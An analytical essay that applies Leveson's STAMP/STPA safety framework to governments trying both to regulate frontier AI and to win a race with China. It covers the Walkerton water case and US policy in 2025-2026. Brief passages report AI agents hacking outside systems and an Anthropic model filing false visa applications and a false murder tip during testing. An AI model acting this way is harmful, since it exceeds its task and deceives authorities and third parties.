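# Governments That Regulate Frontier AI and Want to Win the Race

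## Governments as safety controllers with two goals

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few governments, above all those of the United States and China, can decide what these companies may build and release, and the public expects them to use that power to prevent serious harm. These governments also have a competitiveness goal. They want their own developers to lead foreign rivals, or at least keep up with them, because they see AI as a source of wealth and military strength.

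The two goals are often compatible. No country gains an advantage from a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. The goals conflict when a safety measure requires time, money or computing power that a foreign rival does not have to spend. For example, a government that holds a model back for three more months of testing loses some of its lead, but if it waives the testing to keep that lead, it accepts the danger.

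Governments routinely balance competing goals, and laws, ministries and courts usually keep the tradeoffs within bounds. But no authority stands above a sovereign state to tell it whether regulating frontier AI or winning the race comes first. Safety engineers have studied the same kind of conflict for decades at lower levels, among plant operators, airlines and space agencies, and have fairly precise terms for it.

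### Accidents as failures of control

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) described accidents as failures of control. Older models explain accidents as a chain of broken parts or human slips, each causing the next. Leveson objects that complex systems have accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs produced a false signal as the legs unfolded, the software registered a landing, and it switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The parts worked as specified, but the design did not enforce a rule that the engines must stay on until touchdown.

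Such a rule is a safety constraint, a limit that must hold whatever other goals people pursue. Investigators using Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explain an accident by identifying which constraint was violated and why nobody enforced it.

Enforcement is the work of a controller, which is any person, organisation or device that acts on a process to keep it within limits. To succeed, a controller needs four things: a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of the process, and a way of observing it. A thermostat's goal is the set temperature, its control action is switching the heater on or off, its feedback is the thermometer reading, and its process model is little more than the current temperature and a rule for changing it. A government's control actions are laws, licences, orders and budgets. Its feedback comes from test results, inspections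 and incident reports, and its process model is what ministers and officials believe about the industry, including how dangerous it is. Leveson repeats an old principle of systems theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

A safety control structure is a hierarchy of control loops in which each level sends constraints down and gets information back. In Leveson's general diagram of a regulated American industry, Congress and the state legislatures are at the top. Regulatory agencies, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations are on the next level, followed by company management, then project and operations managers. The operators and automatic controllers that directly control the physical process are at the bottom. Lobbying and accident reports travel up to the legislatures by the same route.

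Leveson would rather have company managers take responsibility for safety, since they control the design directly. She supports government regulation where companies are unwilling or unable to take that responsibility. She also warns that standards can take years to write or change and may fall behind the technology. Both points apply to AI, because developers know far more than any government agency and their products change within months.

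STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. Leveson describes hazard analysis in general as "investigating an accident before it occurs". *STPA Introduction*, by her colleague John Thomas (2020), sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards to avoid, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson illustrates mostly with a dangerous power source behind a door, whose controller must cut the power when the door opens.

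1. The action is missing. The door opens and the controller does not cut the power.
2. The action is wrong in that situation. The controller turns the power on while the door stands open.
3. The timing or order is wrong. The power comes on before the door has fully closed, or goes off too late.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long. This one needs a continuous action, such as a climb to avoid another aircraft that the pilot breaks off early.

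Whether an action is unsafe depends on context. "Power on" is harmless when the door is shut, and a government's permission to release a model is harmless if the model is safe. Failing to act can also be unsafe, so the analysis covers laws that a parliament never passes as well as bad laws that it does pass. This is useful when critics object mostly to what a government has not done.

### Goals, constraints and drift

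Leveson separates performance goals from safety constraints. An organisation may pursue output, profit or speed as hard as it likes within the constraints, and good safety management enforces them while leaving it as much room as possible. A government can therefore want its developers to win, but problems begin when officials treat a safety constraint as something they can trade for a little more speed.

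Constraints can also conflict. A train's doors must open only when the train has stopped at a platform, but passengers must also be able to get out in an emergency between stations. Leveson resolves this with a written exception that allows the doors to open anywhere in an emergency once the train has stopped. She adds that designers have better options if they find such conflicts before making the main decisions.

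Organisations usually drift into being unsafe without deciding to. Leveson writes that most major accidents follow a slow move into a high-risk state, in which "safeguards and controls are relaxed due to conflicting goals and tradeoffs". She argues that risk had been rising for a long time before NASA lost the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, and that confidence had risen too because there had been no recent accident. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) takes this explanation from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who saw behind major accidents "a systematic migration of organizational behavior to the boundaries of safe behavior" under cost pressure in a competitive environment. Each step looks sensible to the person taking it. Because the same pressure drives every step, Rasmussen thought the drift was predictable, so people could in principle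 plan against it.

Rasmussen worked mostly in the process industries, where companies face cost pressure and compete with each other. It is reasonable to guess from his work that governments competing with other states drift in the same way, but his work doesn't show this. In at least one well-documented case, a government drifted while pursuing two goals of its own, with no foreign rival involved.

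### Walkerton

In May 2000, *E. coli* got into the drinking water of Walkerton, a small town in the cattle country of southwestern Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. The province set up a public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor, and Leveson and her colleagues used its findings for a STAMP analysis that runs from the wells up to the provincial cabinet.

At the operators' level, the failure looks like simple incompetence. The town's Well 5, built in 1978, was open to contamination from surface water, so its safety depended on chlorine. Stan and Frank Koebel, the brothers who ran the system, used too little of it, skipped the chlorine measurements on most days and wrote invented figures in the log. They meant no harm. They believed the untreated water was safe and often drank it at the well, and residents had been complaining about the taste of chlorine. The inquiry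 rejected the government representatives' claim that the brothers were the whole cause.

Elected utility commissioners, who had come to focus mainly on finances, oversaw the Koebels. The provincial ministries of Environment and Health were above the commissioners, and the provincial government was above the ministries. In Leveson's control structure, the province had to set up regulators, give them enough resources, and get enough feedback to know whether they were doing their job.

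In 1995 Ontario elected a conservative government that wanted to cut both spending and regulation. It reduced the Ministry of the Environment's budget by 42 per cent, and 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored, tested, inspected and enforced lost their jobs. It also set up a Red Tape Commission to minimise reporting and other requirements on government and industry. The inquiry found that the government had not based the cuts on an assessment of what the ministry needed to meet its legal duties, or of the risk to water quality.

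The most important part of this case is how the two aims affected the feedback. Until 1996 government laboratories tested the towns' water and passed the results to the responsible agencies. That year the province closed the laboratories and left the work to private ones. The requirement to report bad results to the ministry and the local medical officer was only a guideline. This was good enough while the government owned the laboratories, but the guideline did not bind private companies, and nobody made sure they knew about it. In 1997 the Ministry of Health took the unusual step of asking the environment minister for a law on notification. The minister declined and pointed to the guideline. Officials in both ministries raised the problem several times, but the anti-regulatory mood and the Red Tape Commission discouraged any proposal to make reporting compulsory. The province also dropped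 *E. coli* from its own drinking water surveillance programme in 1996 and shut the programme the next year.

By 2000 the remaining channels worked badly. Between January and April the laboratory serving Walkerton repeatedly found coliform bacteria, a sign that surface water was getting in, and notified the Ministry of the Environment five times. The ministry telephoned the utility, accepted its assurances, and did not tell the local medical officer, although the law required it to. In May the utility switched to a laboratory that knew nothing of the guideline and regarded test results as confidential to the client. Local health officials had heard nothing alarming, so they assumed the water was fine, which helped delay the boil-water warning when people began to fall ill.

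The provincial government's control actions, and its omissions, fill all four of the STPA types.

| Type | What the province did or left undone |
|---|---|
| Missing | No law obliging private laboratories to report bad results |
| Wrong | An instruction to ministry staff not to enforce dozens of environmental laws and regulations |
| Wrong order | Closure of the public laboratories before any binding duty to report existed |
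| Stopped too soon | The end of the water surveillance programme in 1997 |

Warnings reached the cabinet, but the government acted only on the risk of lawsuits. The provincial ombudsman, the auditor and the environmental commissioner all criticised the cuts or the monitoring. In January 2000 the environment ministry's own water policy staff reported that, with testing in private hands, no mechanism guaranteed that anyone in authority would learn of contaminated water. The government ignored these warnings. But when senior officials warned in a 1997 memo that the ministry could no longer enforce its rules properly and might face negligence suits after an accident, the government responded with a bill that, among other things, barred such suits.

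The two goals don't explain everything that went wrong. Some of the Koebels' bad practices went back twenty years, and budget cuts had begun before the 1995 election. In 1994 the province started to require continuous chlorine monitoring at wells like Well 5, but it had no programme to apply the rule to existing wells. Automatic monitors with shut-off valves would have prevented the deaths. Leveson also says that handing the tests to private laboratories made the water less safe only because there was no compulsory reporting rule. Ontario could have saved the money and kept the safety constraint by adding one regulation. But compulsory reports are what a campaign against red tape tries to remove. Cutting paperwork therefore damaged the feedback more directly than saving money did, although it looked less harmful.

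### How a higher level settles the conflict

Engineers usually settle a conflict between controllers by putting a higher-level controller in charge of them. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air traffic. If airlines flew when and where they liked, they would all try to land in Chicago or at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so a system-level controller constrains them all.

People can die when it is unclear which of two conflicting instructions takes priority. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the on-board collision-avoidance device and the ground controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the device and the other followed the controller. They would have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source. Leveson proposes that a higher level resolve such conflicts and impose the answer as a constraint, such as a rule about which instruction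 pilots obey.

The other method is to take one of the goals away. After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, the accident board found that the shuttle's safety programme was not independent enough of the programme manager, who had schedules and budgets to meet, and recommended a separate technical authority. The requirements that Leveson's group wrote for the new body used both methods. They ranked safety "first and foremost" in technical decisions and required the people making safety decisions to be independent of cost and schedule. Legislatures have done something similar with agencies that had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety, most famously in nuclear power.

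Separating responsibilities on paper doesn't guarantee much. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one office that approves new drugs and another that watches for harm once they are on sale. The second office could recommend withdrawing a drug, but only the first could order it. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and by 2004 these paid for more than half of its drug centre's budget. That year, the manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it over heart attacks and strokes. Matthieu Couturier's STAMP study of the affair, which Leveson reports, found no obvious gap in how responsibilities were assigned, though the pressures on the people who held them were a problem.

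Still, in each of these cases a higher body had authority over the controller with conflicting goals. Congress, for example, can rewrite the FDA's powers, and did so in 2007. Leveson writes that higher controllers control each controller in the structure, but her diagram needs a top level, which is the legislature.

A sovereign state can copy both methods on itself. It can pass a law that puts safety first, but the same legislature can amend that law in the week a foreign rival releases something better. It can also put the promotion of AI in one ministry and its regulation in another, but the cabinet and the legislature still want both things and set both budgets, so the conflict moves to a higher level of government. Voters have authority over a democratic government, but they may well want both safety and national success too, and they often learn of a danger only after an accident. Courts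 can hold a government to its own laws until it changes them, as Ontario did. A treaty can put a common constraint on several states, but each state enforces it on itself and will want verification, some way of checking that the others are doing the same. How much a given restraint disadvantages a state also depends on what its rivals do, which makes the race a game in the mathematical sense.

A defender of racing can reply that this misdescribes the conflict. If a hostile or careless state would do more harm with the most powerful AI, then falling behind is itself a hazard, and the government is weighing one safety constraint against another. STPA allows this. Leveson says there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only the set that the people with a stake in the system agree to avoid. The argument is a serious one, but the similar conflict over the train doors was resolved by an exception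 that specified in advance when the doors may open. A government that races for safety's sake should likewise specify how large a lead it needs, which tests it will waive to keep that lead, and what evidence would make it stop. Without those limits, the exception never expires, and the people who invoke it are those who already wanted to go faster.

### Three faults that look alike

A government may fail to restrain a dangerous industry because its goals conflict, because it has a mistaken process model, meaning that its officials honestly believe the danger is small, or because it lacks the power to act. These failures look the same from outside because the law is missing in each case, but each involves a different requirement for a controller, and the remedies have little in common. Better tests and reports help a government that is mistaken, while new legal authority or more staff helps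 one that lacks power. Neither remedy does much for a government that understands the danger and has the power to act but has conflicting goals.

Walkerton had all three. The town lacked power. When it was building Well 5 in 1978, provincial officials suggested controls on the use of the surrounding land, but the province had never given the town the legal means to impose them. Several environmental officers in the ministry's local office had a mistaken process model, since they did not know that *E. coli* could kill. So did the Koebels, who had faith in their untreated water. Conflicting goals best explain why the provincial government turned down the reporting law. It had the authority and had the warnings, but it was campaigning against reporting requirements at the time.

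The provincial case involved a mistaken belief as well as a conflict of goals. The inquiry found evidence that the senior people responsible thought the risks were manageable, and no evidence that they had properly assessed them. But they held this belief after cutting the monitoring that could have corrected it and ignoring reports that contradicted it. A conflict of goals can produce a bad process model in this way, and the bad model will later look like an innocent mistake. To tell the two apart, it helps to know whether the government lost track of the danger before or after it stopped funding the monitoring.

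There is a strong case that conflicting goals explain a government's failure to act on an AI danger when it has acknowledged the danger in its own documents, has the legal power to act, and holds back while citing a foreign rival. Ignorance is a simpler explanation if officials have never acknowledged the danger, as is weakness if the developer is in another country beyond the reach of their law. A rule that arrives two years late may only reflect how long governments take to write rules.

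### A state is many bodies

One objection to treating a government as a single controller with two goals is that a state has many parts, and they disagree. It has a legislature, a head of government, ministries, regulators, courts and often regional governments. One agency may want only safety and another only speed, in which case no single body has both goals.

The objection is right about the facts, and STAMP can account for them. Leveson draws on Jacques Leplat, who argued that accidents are most likely where two controllers act on the same process or where their areas of control meet. He cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared activity, although these were a small share of all areas of activity. Leveson also cites Faverge, who linked such problems to the number of management levels between the workers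 and their nearest common boss.

Ontario's two ministries fit this description. The health ministry wanted compulsory notification, and the environment ministry refused it. Neither ministry was sharply divided between two goals itself. Only the provincial government, which had authority over both and had also created the Red Tape Commission, could settle the matter. When two bodies disagree, their dispute becomes a conflict of goals within the first body that has authority over both. This is the most defensible meaning of the claim that a state has two goals. For AI, that body will usually be a cabinet, a president or a legislature. Where a constitution divides power so that nobody has the final say, the conflict may stay unresolved, with one branch ordering restraint while another orders speed.

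The objection is a reason to ask, for any control action, which body took it or failed to take it, and who could have overruled that body. It also offers some hope, because a regulator with only a safety goal can act while the rest of the state hesitates, provided that it has its own legal powers and nobody can quietly cut its funding.

### STAMP studies of AI

Several groups have applied STAMP and STPA to AI, mostly at lower levels of the control structure. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use them to classify the ways people could lose control of AI systems. They consider only a simple control loop during operation and leave systems without a single controller for later work. In their worked example, an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats, so the state appears as a user of AI and not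 as the regulator of the companies that make it. They also set aside whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems, which is where a government's two goals conflict.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) maps the controls around a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Eight participants from the city's staff, its ombudsmen and civil society groups raised hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including wrongful decisions that citizens had no way to contest. The city is not competing with a rival, but the study's point that drawing the control structure is a political choice also applies to governments competing over frontier AI. A diagram that leaves out the cabinet, for example, will not show the cabinet's conflicting goals.

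In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from past disasters to AI and treat incentives as a hazard in their own right, citing business pressure at Boeing as an example. They focus mainly on organisations that build and use AI today, and they reject the framing of AI as a future existential risk. None of these three studies sets out to model a state's own wish to lead.

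The method can include governments. When Leveson's group analysed NASA's new technical authority, they included Congress and the White House in the control structure along with the engineers. They listed about 250 risks, compared with about 100 in NASA's own review, and a small part of the difference came from those extra components. Couturier's Vioxx study went further and modelled the pressures as feedback loops. The more a company expects to earn from a drug, the harder it pushes to keep the drug on the market, and each success raises the expected earnings again. Bad news about side effects pushes the other way, but it has to overcome considerable inertia. In a similar loop for AI, a nation's lead would take the place of earnings, and the government would be part of the loop.

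## The United States: regulating frontier AI while trying to stay ahead of China

American companies build most of the leading frontier models, so the US federal government has more direct power over frontier AI than any other state. It has used that power erratically. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of new models and explicitly did not authorise a licensing system. Ten days later, his Commerce Department told one developer, Anthropic, that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its best models.

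### Dominance as official policy

On January 23, in the first week of his second term, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He had already revoked Joe Biden's AI safety order, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The new order required agencies to review whatever they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of dominance.

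In July, the White House published the plan Trump had asked for, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with the words "Winning the Race" on its cover. In the opening statement, Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan also has safety priorities. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists evaluations, research on interpretability (how models work inside), national security assessments and biosecurity among them.

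By December 2025 the White House regarded state legislatures as the main obstacle. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy, and that "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list the most onerous of these laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information. Ontario's campaign against red tape had also discouraged reporting duties before the Walkerton outbreak. Trump did ask for a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace the state laws, but he set the agencies to work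 without waiting for it.

Trump put the goal most bluntly in September 2026, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and the heads of several rival companies agreed. When a reporter in Ireland asked him about it, Trump said he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also called fears about AI a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard the nation needed was a "strong and smart" president. Later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

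### Review before release

By then Trump's own administration had been taking more control of new models for several months. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models, according to California Insider's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*.

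The White House planned to extend this arrangement with an executive order on May 21. Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

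The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancelled order was about as modest as a federal intervention could be. They conceded that the draft's 90-day window before release would make participating labs ship later than others, and that CAISI might not have had the resources to keep up. One policy analyst had noted that companies released six models in a recent three-month span. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the cyber threat justified these drawbacks.

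On June 2, Trump signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). A developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using a classified benchmark. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It may also work with officials to choose those partners, so that operators of power grids or banks can fix their software first. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as helping someone design a pathogen, would not count as covered.

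The developer also gets little information in return. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for replying. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, adds that without a published standard, a developer can hardly challenge a decision.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export control law, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Officials had found potential vulnerabilities that might allow misuse. They lifted the restriction after a couple of weeks, and DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Jeffrey Kessler, who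 heads export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The administration later influenced releases without sending letters. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were now deciding which companies could have the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said that the White House does not approve releases. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called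 the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it.

Critics of the May draft had feared that it would lead to licensing, and by October something close to licensing existed in secret. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a formal process the government would get its access through back channels, on terms set case by case. Secrecy is useful to a government that wants both to regulate frontier AI and to stay ahead of China, because it lets the White House be strict with one model and lenient with the next. A published rule would bind officials as well as companies, and officials could not lawfully waive it on the grounds that a rival had made progress. Secrecy also prevents Congress and the public from finding out how strict the White House has been with each model.

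### The accord and the SI Force

On September 29, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly hacked into outside systems, Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its main steps are for each company to have internal controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that reads the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories said it might make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

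A White House task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, now oversees these promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The SI Force made its first strong demand on October 9, after Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 false visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Another false submission from an Anthropic model had reached the Philadelphia police as a tip about a murder. The force said that all companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the force did not specify a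 penalty.

A week later the force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle fast-moving AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force had commissioned a study of the risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study is broader than the NSA's benchmark, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, and it will supply much of the force's process model. Sacks, the best-known opponent of regulation in Trump's circle, co-chairs the council. An advocate of one of the government's two goals is therefore helping to estimate the risks of pursuing it, though the council may still assess them accurately.

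In early December, the six companies accepted deadlines for their pledges. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditors are also due to be hired a month before the standards they will audit, which the companies write themselves. An auditor can then check whether a company follows its own rules, but would need a further mandate to assess whether those rules are strict enough.

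### What is binding

A developer can refuse CAISI's tests, the 30-day review and the accord's audits without breaking any federal law. The SI Force's reporting demand is a command with no stated penalty. The administration's influence over releases is harder to classify because the White House does not officially approve them, but since June 12 any developer that ignores a request has had reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

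The legally binding federal controls come from older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, including export control law and criminal laws against computer intrusion. In its June 2 order, the White House told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the computer intrusion laws. Companies also face product liability suits, which Sacks said in September give developers a reason to be careful even without new regulation.

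The FTC is investigating AI developers under consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can use subpoenas to compel companies to provide information that the SI Force can only request. But the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices, and a developer that honestly described a dangerous model might not be deceiving anyone. Ferguson is also in an awkward position because he chairs the agency investigating two of the companies and helps lead the body that negotiates voluntary pledges with them.

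California, New York and Illinois have binding safety laws for frontier AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trump's December 2025 order named a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination but none of these three. But the order's test is whether a state law conflicts with a policy of AI dominance through minimal regulatory burdens, which is broad enough to cover them.

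### Three bills and one department

Congress could replace all this with a statute. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems, and other members promoted a mandatory "kill switch". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November election. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that he said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined more than a dozen other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that companies decide how far their voluntary promises extend.

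By December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill and sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER: Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
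| MONITOR: Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | A licensing system, with approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI (discussion draft): Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding standards, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions |

MONITOR would put into law roughly what the administration already does informally. SAFE would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, which matters because a developer can run a model internally for months before the public sees it. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this, together with the limits on growth, as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

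SAFE's weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it at the start of 2027. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors of all three bills will probably have to reintroduce them in the next one, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

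None of the bills would override stronger state laws, whereas a draft that Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, published in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which it defined as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Safety groups objected that a federal minimum would become a maximum.

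All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Commerce helps companies export, and Trump's order of December 2025 made it responsible for listing state laws that get in the way of AI dominance. If Congress adds safety regulation, the department will have something close to a dual mandate, and its secretary will work for a president who wants to win the race. Choosing Commerce is reasonable in some respects, because CAISI already has the testing agreements and a new agency would need time to hire experts. Commerce also imposed the strictest control so far, the June licence requirement. But Lutnick lifted that requirement within weeks, and a regulator whose head the president can dismiss would find it hard to keep a popular American model off the market while a Chinese one was catching up.

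### Four unsafe control actions

The table gives one American action or omission for each of the four STPA types. An action can be included even if nobody was harmed.

| Type and action | Hazard | Context | Competitiveness reason offered | Strongest case that it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: Congress has set no binding safety standards for frontier AI | A company uses or releases a dangerous model, and officials have no safety law with which to stop it | AI agents had hacked outside systems in the summer of 2026 | Johnson: regulation could smother innovation, and losing the edge over China would threaten national security | Officials test many models anyway and can fall back on export controls |
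| Wrong: Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws (December 2025) | Developers lose binding safety duties | No federal standard existed to replace them | AI companies must be free of cumbersome regulation in order to win | An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and 50 sets of rules are a burden, above all for start-ups |
| Mistimed: Trump put off the model review order from May 21 to June 2, 2026 | A model that can exploit software flaws spreads before defenders have mended them | Such models already existed | The order might get in the way of the lead over China | The delay was 12 days, and the order only started work on a voluntary framework |
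| Stopped too soon: Trump ended Biden's safety order and had agencies undo measures taken under it (January 2025) | The government loses information about dangerous capabilities | The replacement plan was not due for 180 days | The measures were barriers to American innovation | Models of that time could not find and exploit serious flaws at scale |

The missing law is the most serious of the four. Voluntary tests need the company's consent, and export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law because they regulate who may have a model. They can require a developer to make the model safer only as a condition of lifting the controls. The postponement in May probably did the least harm. Agencies had 60 days from June 2 to design the framework, so even with an earlier signature they are unlikely to have had anything ready before Anthropic's models caused alarm in June.

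The postponement is nevertheless the clearest example of a conflict of goals. The administration had acknowledged the danger in its own draft and needed no new law to set up a voluntary review, but it held back to protect the US lead over China. The other rows are less clear. Congress has failed for years to pass even narrow rules for the technology industry, so it might have been just as slow without a race. In January 2025, officials could honestly have believed that the models were not very dangerous. Trump's remarks in September 2026 also suggest a mistaken process model, since he said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he believes this, he would have reason to refuse a slowdown even without a foreign rival. By then, though, his agencies had been acting on some of the dangers for months.

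Some faults have no visible connection to the race. The June letter to Anthropic was arguably also mistimed, because it arrived shortly after the company had released the models, but nobody cited competitiveness as the reason for the timing. The simplest explanation is that the government had no working procedure for checking a model before its release, although the cancellation in May had made that problem worse.

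### Leadership as a safety measure

Trump's supporters can argue that the goals do not conflict, because American regulation slows American companies but not Chinese ones, and so makes it more likely that a hostile government will have the most powerful AI first. Trump said in September that winning would help to address the risks, and Johnson described losing the lead as a national security threat. In June, Sacks put the lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

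The argument is strongest in cybersecurity. If an American model can find software flaws six months before a Chinese one, hospitals, banks and utilities have six months to fix them. The June order follows this logic by providing early access for trusted partners and a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the fixes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those in the White House who took the risks seriously and wanted the May order signed. But a lead does not produce safety by itself. Defenders benefit only if they get the model before attackers do, which requires the kind of review that Trump had called off to protect the lead.

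The argument holds more generally only if, among other things, the main danger comes from a rival taking the lead. This is plausible for military uses or for a deliberate cyberattack by a foreign state. It is not true of accidents, because a model that escapes its developer's control can do as much damage if the developer is American. American leadership did nothing to prevent the false visa applications and the false murder tip, which were minor but came from a leading American company and happened on American government systems.

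The safety measures must also shorten the lead enough to matter. On Sacks's estimate, a 30-day review takes between a ninth and a sixth of the lead, and the 90-day window in the May draft would have taken between a third and a half. Both figures assume that the review delays release for its full length and that China does not slow down. If every release comes 30 days late, American releases stay 30 days behind their old schedule, and the delay does not grow unless developers wait for one release before starting on the next model. A 30-day review therefore looks tolerable even to someone who accepts Sacks's estimate and wants to win, but a review of several months would give up a substantial part of the lead.

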